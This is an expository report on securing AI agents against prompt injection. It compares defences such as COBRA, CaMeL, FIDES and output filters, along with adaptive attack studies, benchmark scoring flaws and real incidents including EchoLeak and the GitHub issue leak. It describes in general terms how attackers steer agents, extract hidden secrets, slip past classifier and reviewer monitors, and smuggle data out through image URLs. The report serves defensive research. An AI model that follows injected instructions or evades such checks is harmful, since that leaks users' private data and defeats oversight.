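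Other attacks failed because the plan asked a narrow question. When a plan asked specifically for a button, the search did not return the image advertisement, because an image contains no button. Narrower questions leave less room for false answers, but they cannot solve the problem completely. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a one-bit answer can be enough for an attack to succeed, because one false "yes" sends the program down the attacker's branch.

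### Data-flow integrity

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) describes branch steering as a failure of data-flow integrity. An agent has this property if untrusted data cannot influence which approved branch runs or set the security-critical arguments of its actions. Control-flow integrity, as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, allows untrusted data to do both.

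The definition can be written as two equations. Let p be the plan, t the trusted data, and u and u′ any two versions of the untrusted data:

branch(p, t, u) = branch(p, t, u′)

critical_arguments(p, t, u) = critical_arguments(p, t, u′)

Taken literally, this is a kind of noninterference, and it would rule out many useful plans. Suppose the user says, "Buy this kettle if it costs at most $50." If an outside seller sets the price, the decision to buy has to depend on the seller's data.

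COBRA, the defence that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, enforces a weaker condition. Untrusted data may choose a branch or fill in an argument, provided that the result stays within limits fixed in advance:

For every u, each web request or tool call made on branch b satisfies C(b).

C(b) stands for the limits the planner wrote for branch b. The seller can still cause the purchase by showing $40. But if the request has a price field and the limit ties it to the displayed price, a request for $80 will fail.

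*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "data-flow integrity" differently, to mean marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking calls that would send it to unauthorised destinations. A false cookie notice that leaks nothing would not violate that rule. Two products could therefore both claim data-flow integrity and stop different attacks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that tracing data into a call's arguments is insufficient because untrusted text can act as a condition that changes the agent's next action without appearing in the call.

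### Limits for each branch

COBRA covers actions on websites and calls to tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It works as follows:

1. The planner reads the user's request and descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved, then writes a branching program. If the program needs a security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it at this stage.
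2. Ordinary code parses the program and lists its actions and branches.
3. The planner adds limits to each branch, such as the permitted sites, operations, tools, field values and arguments. It has still seen nothing from the current run.
4. During the run, the quarantined model returns values in a declared format, such as a number or a date. The interpreter uses them to select a branch.
5. COBRA inserts these values into the branch's limits and combines them with the limits of any enclosing branches. When the program leaves a branch, that branch's permissions expire.
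6. Two proxies check every outgoing web request and MCP call against the current limits.

The last step gets around the problem with clicks. Meng and colleagues had observed that a click has no fixed meaning, but the web request it triggers usually does. For example, a particular request to GitLab, a site for managing software projects, adds a security key to the user's account no matter how the agent reached the button. COBRA uses a modified version of Meng and colleagues' proxy.

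To interpret requests, the proxy needs a list of a site's operations, which Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap. Without one, COBRA can limit which sites the agent contacts but not what it does there. The user must approve each sitemap and tool description, and any later changes to them.

Meng and colleagues say that their system already stops branch steering, because it never relies on the screen to interpret an action. This is true when the steered click would trigger a forbidden request. But their system fixes one set of permissions for the whole task and does not track whether untrusted data caused a request. Zingrillo and colleagues object that a steered agent could use a permission meant for another part of the task. COBRA's expiring permissions deal with this, but the planner has to anticipate each part of the task.

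The request to pay Acme does not include the account number, which is a security-critical value. Unless the plan can take the number from an authorised source, COBRA has to ask the user for it before the assistant opens the invoice. This prevents a payment to the changed account number in the invoice, as long as the user gets the right number from somewhere else.

### Results on STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test COBRA. The benchmark has 101 tasks across nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medical doses. Running some tasks in several configurations gives 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones.

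Only 74 of the 199 attack cases could run on the two comparison agents, because those agents lack features such as MCP calls. In those cases, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent, in which a single model reads the screen and chooses each action, and 89.5% of the time against the plain two-model design. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. It kept 97% of the plain two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks and wrongly blocked four of the 138 cases.

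The researchers divided the attacks into nine suites, each aimed at one protection. They ran every attack against full COBRA and again with the targeted protection switched off.

| Protection | Attack cases | Success with it off | Success against the plain two-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on field values | 26 | 100% | 96% |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 100% | 88% |
| Check on MCP calls | 15 | 67% | – |
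| Shared limits for web requests and MCP calls | 72 | 100% | 89% |
| Rules on where critical values come from | 33 | 55% | 100% |
| Detection of changed descriptions | 5 | 80% | – |
| Separation of planning from the screen | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| Expiry of old permissions | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| Limits through nested branches | 5 | 80% | 100% |

The last column covers only the cases that the plain agent could run.

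These ablations are useful evidence that the attacks were real and that each protection helps stop them. Where attack success stayed below 100%, another check had stopped the rest. But Zingrillo and colleagues designed the suites around protections that COBRA already had. A weakness that no protection addresses would have no suite, so the benchmark is unlikely to reveal it.

The 89% result against the plain agent in the separation suite is surprising because that agent already separates the planner from the screen. A likely explanation is that the benchmark is scored on web requests, while the plain agent's guarantee covers clicks. A planned click on a deceptive button can send a request that was not in the plan.

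The scoring also favours COBRA. An attack counts as successful only when the harmful action violates the limits active at that point. If the planner wrote a limit that was too loose, a harmful action could satisfy it and not count. COBRA's 0% therefore shows that it enforced its limits in these cases, but is weaker evidence that the limits were right.

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how a source-based rule can be too loose. Such a rule blocks a recipient address from untrusted content but accepts one from a trusted source, even if the user never asked to contact that person. Their system also checks tool-call arguments against the user's request. It wrongly blocked none of 200 ordinary harmless tasks and four of 50 harder ones. COBRA can express similar limits, but only if its planner writes them.

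The 89.5% is not CaMeL's failure rate, because the plain two-model agent left out CaMeL's data-flow policies. The omission is understandable for an agent that acts through clicks, but an agent with named payment and email tools could have used the policies. The attackers in the threat model know how COBRA works but cannot see the committed plan or adapt to it. Foerster and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker, who can roughly predict the plan.

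### Attacks outside the threat model

Zingrillo and colleagues also ran COBRA on four benchmarks built by other researchers, with 1,312 attacks in total. COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks that they considered within the scope of the protections under test. The other 53 were out of scope for several reasons.

| Benchmark | Attacks | In scope, all blocked | Out of scope | Why they were out of scope |
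|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30 | They use channels that the web proxy does not inspect, such as outgoing mail |
| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2 | The harm lies in the meaning of text that the agent may post |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 | A compromised server does something harmful in response to a normal call |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 | They target command names on the host, the connection, or bugs in the client or server |

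The 30 OS-Harm attacks still failed, because the planner never saw the injected instructions. The plain two-model agent also stopped all 51 attacks, so the researchers tested the proxy separately with an agent they had told to obey the injected text. All 21 of that agent's unauthorised web requests succeeded without the proxy, and none did with it.

The total is weak evidence about branch steering, because 96% of the attacks in scope come from MCPTox. Those attacks change which tool the agent calls or the arguments it passes, and COBRA can compare both directly with the plan. With the attacks present, COBRA completed 79% of the MCPTox tasks, compared with 100% without enforcement. Most of the failures came from poor plans rather than blocked legitimate calls.

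WASP is a better test of what COBRA needs in practice. With sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks in scope. Without them, 14 succeeded, because the agent was allowed to contact the site and the proxy could not distinguish one operation there from another. In one example, the user wanted to comment on an issue, but the injected text made the agent request a new access key on the same site.

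Few websites publish agent sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that crawls a site and drafts a sitemap for it. The drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. People still have to check the drafts and update them when the site changes.

COBRA's main test of usefulness also had no sitemaps. On 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with added tools, COBRA completed 36.8% within five attempts, using GPT-5 to plan and UI-TARS to read the screen. UI-TARS alone completed 23.5%, but much of the difference probably comes from adding a stronger model. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8%, compared with 51.0% for the same model as a standard agent. It is still unknown how much COBRA would reduce task completion across a broad range of computer tasks if it had full control over each site's operations.

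### Effects that the proxies cannot see

A reference monitor has to check every action, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls complete mediation. COBRA does this only for web requests and MCP calls. A mail program may send messages through its own protocol, and a desktop application can write straight to the disk. Control-flow integrity still restricts the agent to planned clicks and keystrokes in these programs, but COBRA has no proxy to check what the programs do. Zingrillo and colleagues say the checks are hard to extend because such applications have no common interface that describes their actions.

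Even a web request may leave out the value the proxy needs to check. If a shop's checkout request lists only the items, the proxy cannot compare the total with the user's limit. COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review could show a false one. Meng and colleagues propose that the shop's developers identify the part of the page that holds the real total, so that the proxy can read it there. They also note that a rule allowing a purchase under $50 allows two purchases of $49, unless the proxy counts them.

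### Showing the planner part of the screen

CaMeL for screens and COBRA both lose usefulness because the planner cannot see the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) relaxes this restriction by having site owners mark the parts of a page that outsiders can write. The browser hides those parts from the planner, which can query a quarantined model about them and receive answers in restricted formats, such as a number or a yes or no.

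Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, reverses the default by hiding the whole screen and revealing only areas that fixed rules identify as trusted. A missing rule therefore makes the agent less useful but not less safe. In one test, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the screen version of CaMeL using the same model. No attack on SA-CUA succeeded. The threat model assumes that the user has listed trustworthy sites and contacts, and that nobody has broken into them.

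SA-CUA also has a way to use values from untrusted areas. A component that never sees the value uses trusted sources to work out the expected value, and ordinary code then compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value they chose accepted. The Acme assistant could check the account number on an invoice against a saved one this way, but it would have no saved number for a new supplier's first invoice, so the payment would not go through.

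## What fixed and adaptive tests show

Most published defences have no formal proof, so the evidence for them comes from tests. The strength of that evidence depends on who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers knew the defence and how many tries they had.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

AgentDojo simulates four places where an agent might work: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with mail, a calendar and files. Each comes with tools, tasks for a user to request and goals for an attacker. For each pair of task and goal, AgentDojo puts the attacker's text into something the agent will read, runs the agent, and uses ordinary code to check what changed in the simulated world. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, count 949 of these cases rather than 629, probably because the benchmark has grown.

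In one case that Narisetty and colleagues traced, the user asked how many appointments they had on 15 May. A calendar entry contained instructions to send an outsider a security code from one of the user's emails and then delete that email. The agent read the entry, ignored the instructions and listed three appointments, so AgentDojo recorded a completed task and a failed attack.

Testers run many such cases to measure three things: the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. They need all three because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

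The attacker's goal varies from case to case, but the wording around it usually comes from a single template, which presents the goal as an important instruction to carry out before the user's task. Anyone designing a defence can read this template and tune a prompt against it or train a model on similar text. A low score then shows only that the defence stops this template, but researchers often took it as evidence of protection against attackers in general.

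The template can also be too weak to show whether a defence works. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, it never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, whether the model had no defence or any one of seven. When the researchers searched for better wording, their attacks succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

Scoring errors distort the results further. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks that no agent could complete because the attacker's text overwrites something the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill. In another task, the agent must send somebody a summary, but the task counts as complete only if that person's inbox grows by exactly one message. Correcting such cases raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

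They found a worse problem in a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose them. When they removed this step, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. Progent reported a fall from 70.3% to 3.9% on the same benchmark, and its starting figure is probably inflated for the same reason.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

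In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences of four kinds: prompts that reinforce the user's request or the model's safety rules, models trained on known attacks, classifiers that screen text, and methods that rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

All the attackers repeatedly proposed text, scored the defended system's response and revised the most promising attempts. In the search version, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target per case. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model's weights changed as it learned what worked against a particular defence. A third version, used against only one defence, relied on gradients, which require access to a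 model's internals. The researchers also recruited more than 500 human attackers through an online contest.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against the SecAlign model, for example, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The table gives results for seven defences that developers can add to any model.

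| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off tool output) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
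| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

These models are old, so the rates do not describe current models. The gap between the fixed and adaptive results is the more lasting finding.

The 90% success rate is the share of searches that found at least one text that worked within 800 queries, not the share of messages that got through. The contest measured success per message. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON made each attempt much less likely to work, but it did not stop an attacker who could keep trying.

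The attack on MELON also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Against a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about the second run. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it quickly wrote text that took effect only during the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

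People were still better than the search. The contestants together broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran once. The best single person to try all 29 broke 75%.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the automated attacks. The search mostly improved the wording of known ideas, such as presenting the harmful action as a step the user's task requires. The defences therefore failed against classes of attack their designers already knew. A low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence stops even those classes, so it can hardly support a claim about new ones.

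The study left out CaMeL and similar designs. Their plans do not depend on what the agent reads, so the attacks were certain to fail in most of the selected cases. It also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which the researchers thought less realistic. In those tasks, Garby and colleagues found 47 combinations of task and attack in which the attack could succeed with an ordinary plan. A useful adaptive test of CaMeL would focus on cases like these. Nasr and colleagues similarly recommend tasks in which the agent's actions depend partly on the data.

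### Two defences with the same score

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer, a language model that rewrites every tool result to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, fixed attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time with no defence and never with the Sanitizer. CaMeL's published attack success rate was also zero. When there was no attack, agents completed 74% of tasks with the Sanitizer and 54% with CaMeL, so on these numbers the Sanitizer looks like the better defence.

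But the two zeros have different causes. CaMeL's planner never receives the planted text, while the Sanitizer has to recognise it, and a test with easily recognisable attacks cannot reveal the difference. The researchers suspected this and designed a harder three-stage test for the Slack tasks, running each stage only on cases where the earlier ones had failed. They applied it to the Sanitizer and to PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find suspicious passages and then deletes them.

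| Stage | Added successes, PromptArmor | Added successes, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 8.0% | 0% |
| Seven templates that disguise the attack as harmless metadata | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| A model that knows the defence and revises its text ten times | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mostly in the second stage, where seven fixed but unfamiliar attack templates were enough to break it without any adaptation. The Sanitizer resisted those templates better but did worse in the adaptive stage. The 30% success rate against it probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve, since the test allowed only ten revisions, compared with 800 queries in the study of twelve defences.

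### A filter in ordinary code

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran a longer series of attacks. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They attacked a chatbot with three secrets in its instructions, including a login token and a database ID. The attacker was a user of the chatbot, so the injections were direct. The chatbot had no tools to misuse.

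Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both the attacker and the chatbot. In each round, the attacker sent ten messages, then rewrote the most successful ones and tried strategies it had neglected. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in total.

After 25 rounds, none of the defended chatbots had given everything away. But with longer campaigns, five defences eventually allowed a near-complete leak:

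| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |

Leaks stayed near zero for most of each campaign, then jumped in a single round. A tester who had stopped at round 200 would have had little warning about the last two.

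The two configurations with an output filter never leaked. This filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each configuration three times, with 500 rounds and 5,000 attacks per run. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but that is the number for each configuration, and the two together faced 30,000.

The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring program checked for leaks in much the same way as the filter, by searching the reply for the secret as written. The researchers acknowledge that if the model had spelled out the token letter by letter or put it into a simple code, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. A count of zero was therefore close to certain before the first attack, and more attacks of any kind would hardly have changed it.

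The filter guarantees that no reply contains the secret verbatim, but the operator wants a broader guarantee that no outsider learns the secret. Against other defences, the attacker sometimes extracted information by watching how the model's refusals changed. A filter that searches replies for the secret would miss this kind of leak.

The study's headline claim, that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, also needs qualifying, because a combination of all the defences except the output filter leaked no secret in 5,000 attacks. Only 23 attacks leaked anything, which was fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name, and the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each full secret adds 0.30. The combination therefore did as well as the output filter on the number of secrets stolen. The better reason to prefer the filter is that its code blocks verbatim secrets whatever the model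 does.

### Progent under a different attack

Progent can let a language model loosen its rules during a task, and Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model in June 2026. They wrote an injection that disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the permitted calls. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and they ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, repeating each task three times.

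| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under fixed attack, no defence | Same, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, because attack success fell by nine-tenths and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, which may explain some of the fall in attack success, but attack success still fell by more than task completion. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

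The 2.6% is harder to interpret. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, because the attacker can always reuse the fixed text. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that by making the action sound routine, they also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They did not run the new attack against an undefended agent, which would have shown how strong the attack was. If it had succeeded there only 3% of the time, little of the low success rate would be due to Progent.

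The researchers also used a single handwritten template and did not revise it after failures, so their attack was much weaker than the searches that broke the twelve earlier defences. On the banking tasks, it did slightly better than the fixed attack, by 1.8 points. They describe this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than both of the deviations they report, 0.7 and 1.3. With three runs of so few tasks, it could still be due to chance.

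The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds tools on the same principle as Progent. The researchers say their result is consistent with the idea that checks outside the model are harder to beat, but they do not claim to have established it. The next step they propose is an attack that uses only authorised actions. STEER-Bench contains attacks of this general kind, but its designers built it around a different defence.

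Narisetty and colleagues report that *AgentDyn* retested CaMeL and Progent on a benchmark of open-ended, changing tasks and found problems with assigning policies and with legitimate work being blocked. These problems don't break the defences' guarantees, but they give operators a reason to loosen their policies. They are hard to notice on AgentDojo because a planner can prepare for most of that benchmark's tasks in advance.

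### What zero successes show

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero successes in AgentDojo's 629 cases would give an upper bound of about 0.5%, and zero in 15,000 attacks gives 0.02%.

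Even where the assumptions hold, the bound applies to a single attempt. An attacker with a 0.02% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. For example, the defence with security rules at both ends of its instructions leaked no secret in its first 250 attacks, which would put the upper bound at 1.2% per attack. The near-complete leak came after roughly 2,700 attacks, a rate far below that bound.

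The assumptions also often fail. AgentDojo's cases share a template, so 629 failures are closer to one attack tried in 629 situations than to 629 different attacks. Adaptive attempts depend on each other because each round builds on the last, so for the output filter it makes more sense to count whole campaigns. All three campaigns against each configuration failed. With n = 3, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the success rate, so based on these results alone, the next campaign could be more likely than not to succeed.

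The most serious limit is that p depends on the source of the attacks. The 0.02% bound applies only to messages that one attacking program, with its 40 or so strategies, would send to one chatbot. If a different kind of message would make the model encode the secret, it could succeed every time, and the 15,000 failures would be just as likely. Increasing n tightens the bound for the kinds of attack in the test but never bounds the success rate of kinds the test left out.

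### Success over repeated attempts

A low success rate for a single attempt can also mislead, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, show. The middle column of the table adds the rates that would result if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

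Accounts of the test differ. Narisetty and colleagues describe it as adaptive red-teaming in coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan.

The measured rate rises steeply but falls well short of 99%. One likely reason is that some cases are much easier to break than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the rest, the expected rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the measured ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it fits two adjustable numbers to only three results. If it is roughly right, another hundred attempts of the same kind would achieve little, because the remaining 37% of cases would be safe from them. Another class of attack might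 still break those cases.

An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts, so a good result in one setting doesn't show that a model is safe in another. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

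Newer models do much better. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes indirect-injection benchmark results for several models, including Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
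| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its rivals', but the differences are large. Opus 5 still fails ten times as often over 15 attempts as over one. If attempts were independent, its failure rate would reach about 18% over 100 attempts. An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. At the single-attempt rate of 0.2%, a message sent to 10,000 assistants would work on about 20 of them, if the benchmark rate carried over to real mail.

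The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, but only for similar scenarios, so the test does not fully support the headline. For example, a false cookie notice that contains no instruction may be very different from the attacks tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released two more models, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With a new model every month or two, published results may soon describe a system that few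 people still use, while attackers can keep revising their methods against the current one.

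## What deployed agents show

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell agents that share part of CaMeL's design, but none of them describes a product whose planner writes the whole program before any model reads untrusted text. In an August 2026 article in SC Media, a security trade publication, an employee of the security company Sophos says that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The developers' own documents support the claim about CaMeL, but the claim about the dual-LLM pattern needs qualifying.

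### Which products use part of the design

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern partly inspired Google's User Alignment Critic, a second model that approves or vetoes each action the agent proposes. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirms that the critic is part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for carrying out tasks on the web.

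The isolated model writes the plan in CaMeL, but in Chrome it acts only as a critic, reviewing steps proposed by a planner that reads web pages. Parker calls that planner inherently vulnerable to injection. Chrome therefore doesn't have control-flow integrity. An attacker who steers the planner can get any action past the critic if it looks like part of the user's task, and paying an invoice would look like part of the task whatever the account number. Chrome also has some fixed rules, such as asking the user before the agent opens a banking site.

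Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar reviewer in its "auto mode", which replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations, so planted text cannot reach it directly and the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. But the reviewer is a language model, and in Anthropic's tests it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

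Microsoft has come closest to shipping a formal design. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). By default, the toolkit sends untrusted results to a quarantined model instead of the main one. This is the dual-LLM pattern, and developers could use it three months before the SC Media article appeared. But FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

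Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second trial, in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The trial version keeps one label for everything the agent has read so far and enforces policies for selected tools on one server.

| Product | Does the planner read untrusted text? | What checks an action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Yes | A model that does not see page content, plus some fixed rules | In use |
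| Claude Code auto mode | Yes | A model that does not see tool results | Default on most plans since August 2026 |
| Agent Framework with FIDES | Not by default | Ordinary code that reads labels | Experimental, off by default |
| Copilot CLI with FIDES | Yes, but a label records it | Ordinary code that reads labels | Experimental, off by default |

### What stands in the way

To convert a typical coding agent to CaMeL, a developer has to replace its step-by-step loop with a planner that commits to a plan in advance, which means building a different agent. FIDES requires less rebuilding because it keeps the loop and handles the labels in the surrounding software.

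For each tool on a server that does not supply its own labels, somebody also has to give Microsoft's gateway three things: a description of the structure of the tool's output, a function that works out the labels on its results, and a policy. A company with a hundred such tools could have three hundred pieces to write and maintain. To save work, Microsoft suggests deriving the rules from notes that tool developers already attach, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but a tool with a false note would then get the wrong rule.

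In the May release, FIDES treated unlabelled output as trusted, so a forgotten label could let an attack through. According to Microsoft's documentation, unlabelled output is now untrusted by default, so a forgotten label is more likely to block a legitimate call than to allow an attack.

These defences also make agents less useful. With CaMeL, agents complete fewer tasks on AgentDojo. With FIDES, once untrusted text enters the agent's context, everything in the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. An assistant that had read one stranger's email could then be blocked from paying an unrelated bill. Anthropic says sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach on a computer, have a similar problem because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation.

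FIDES can also ask the user instead of refusing a call, but this exposes it to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) helps to quantify the problem. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

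Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so real users may be more careful. But even if real users were three times as careful, most of the dangerous commands would get through.

### Leaks from GitHub and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker controlled only the text of an issue, a kind of bug report, in a public project, and used it to request a comment containing information from a private project. When someone with access to both projects asked an agent to handle the issue, the agent posted the private information publicly.

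The attack broke control flow, because the issue's text determined which project the agent opened, and confidentiality, because private data reached the public. CaMeL's guarantee would have stopped it if the user had asked for something narrow, such as a summary of the issue, because the plan would have contained no call to the private project. But if the user had asked the agent to resolve the issue, the plan might have included both reading private code and posting a comment, and protection would then have depended on a policy against posting private data.

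Microsoft and GitHub responded with labels of this kind. GitHub's server can now mark material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private projects as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds is not allowed to post publicly. The labels are optional. A private project can also contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in, and an injection in that text would be labelled as trusted.

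EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail. The attacker only had to send an email, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with private documents, and text in the email led it to include private data in the web address of an image. The victim's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

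Control-flow integrity would not have been enough here, because Copilot only had to search and answer, and the user had asked for both. The leak happened when the answer appeared on the screen. CaMeL's tags could have prevented it only if the designers had treated loading an image as a way of sending data and written a policy for it. Microsoft's article on information-flow control now suggests doing this by treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

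A fixed rule about which web addresses an agent may open can still have gaps. Claude's chat assistant may open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. This restriction is meant to stop it from hiding private data in an address. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) admired the design but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a gap in it.

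### The Claude Code case

In the August 2026 attack on Claude Code, no single step looked like an instruction to do harm. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, asked the agent to summarise a web page, and it ended up running his code on the computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger controlled a website, how its server responded to requests, and an archive of files the server offered for download.

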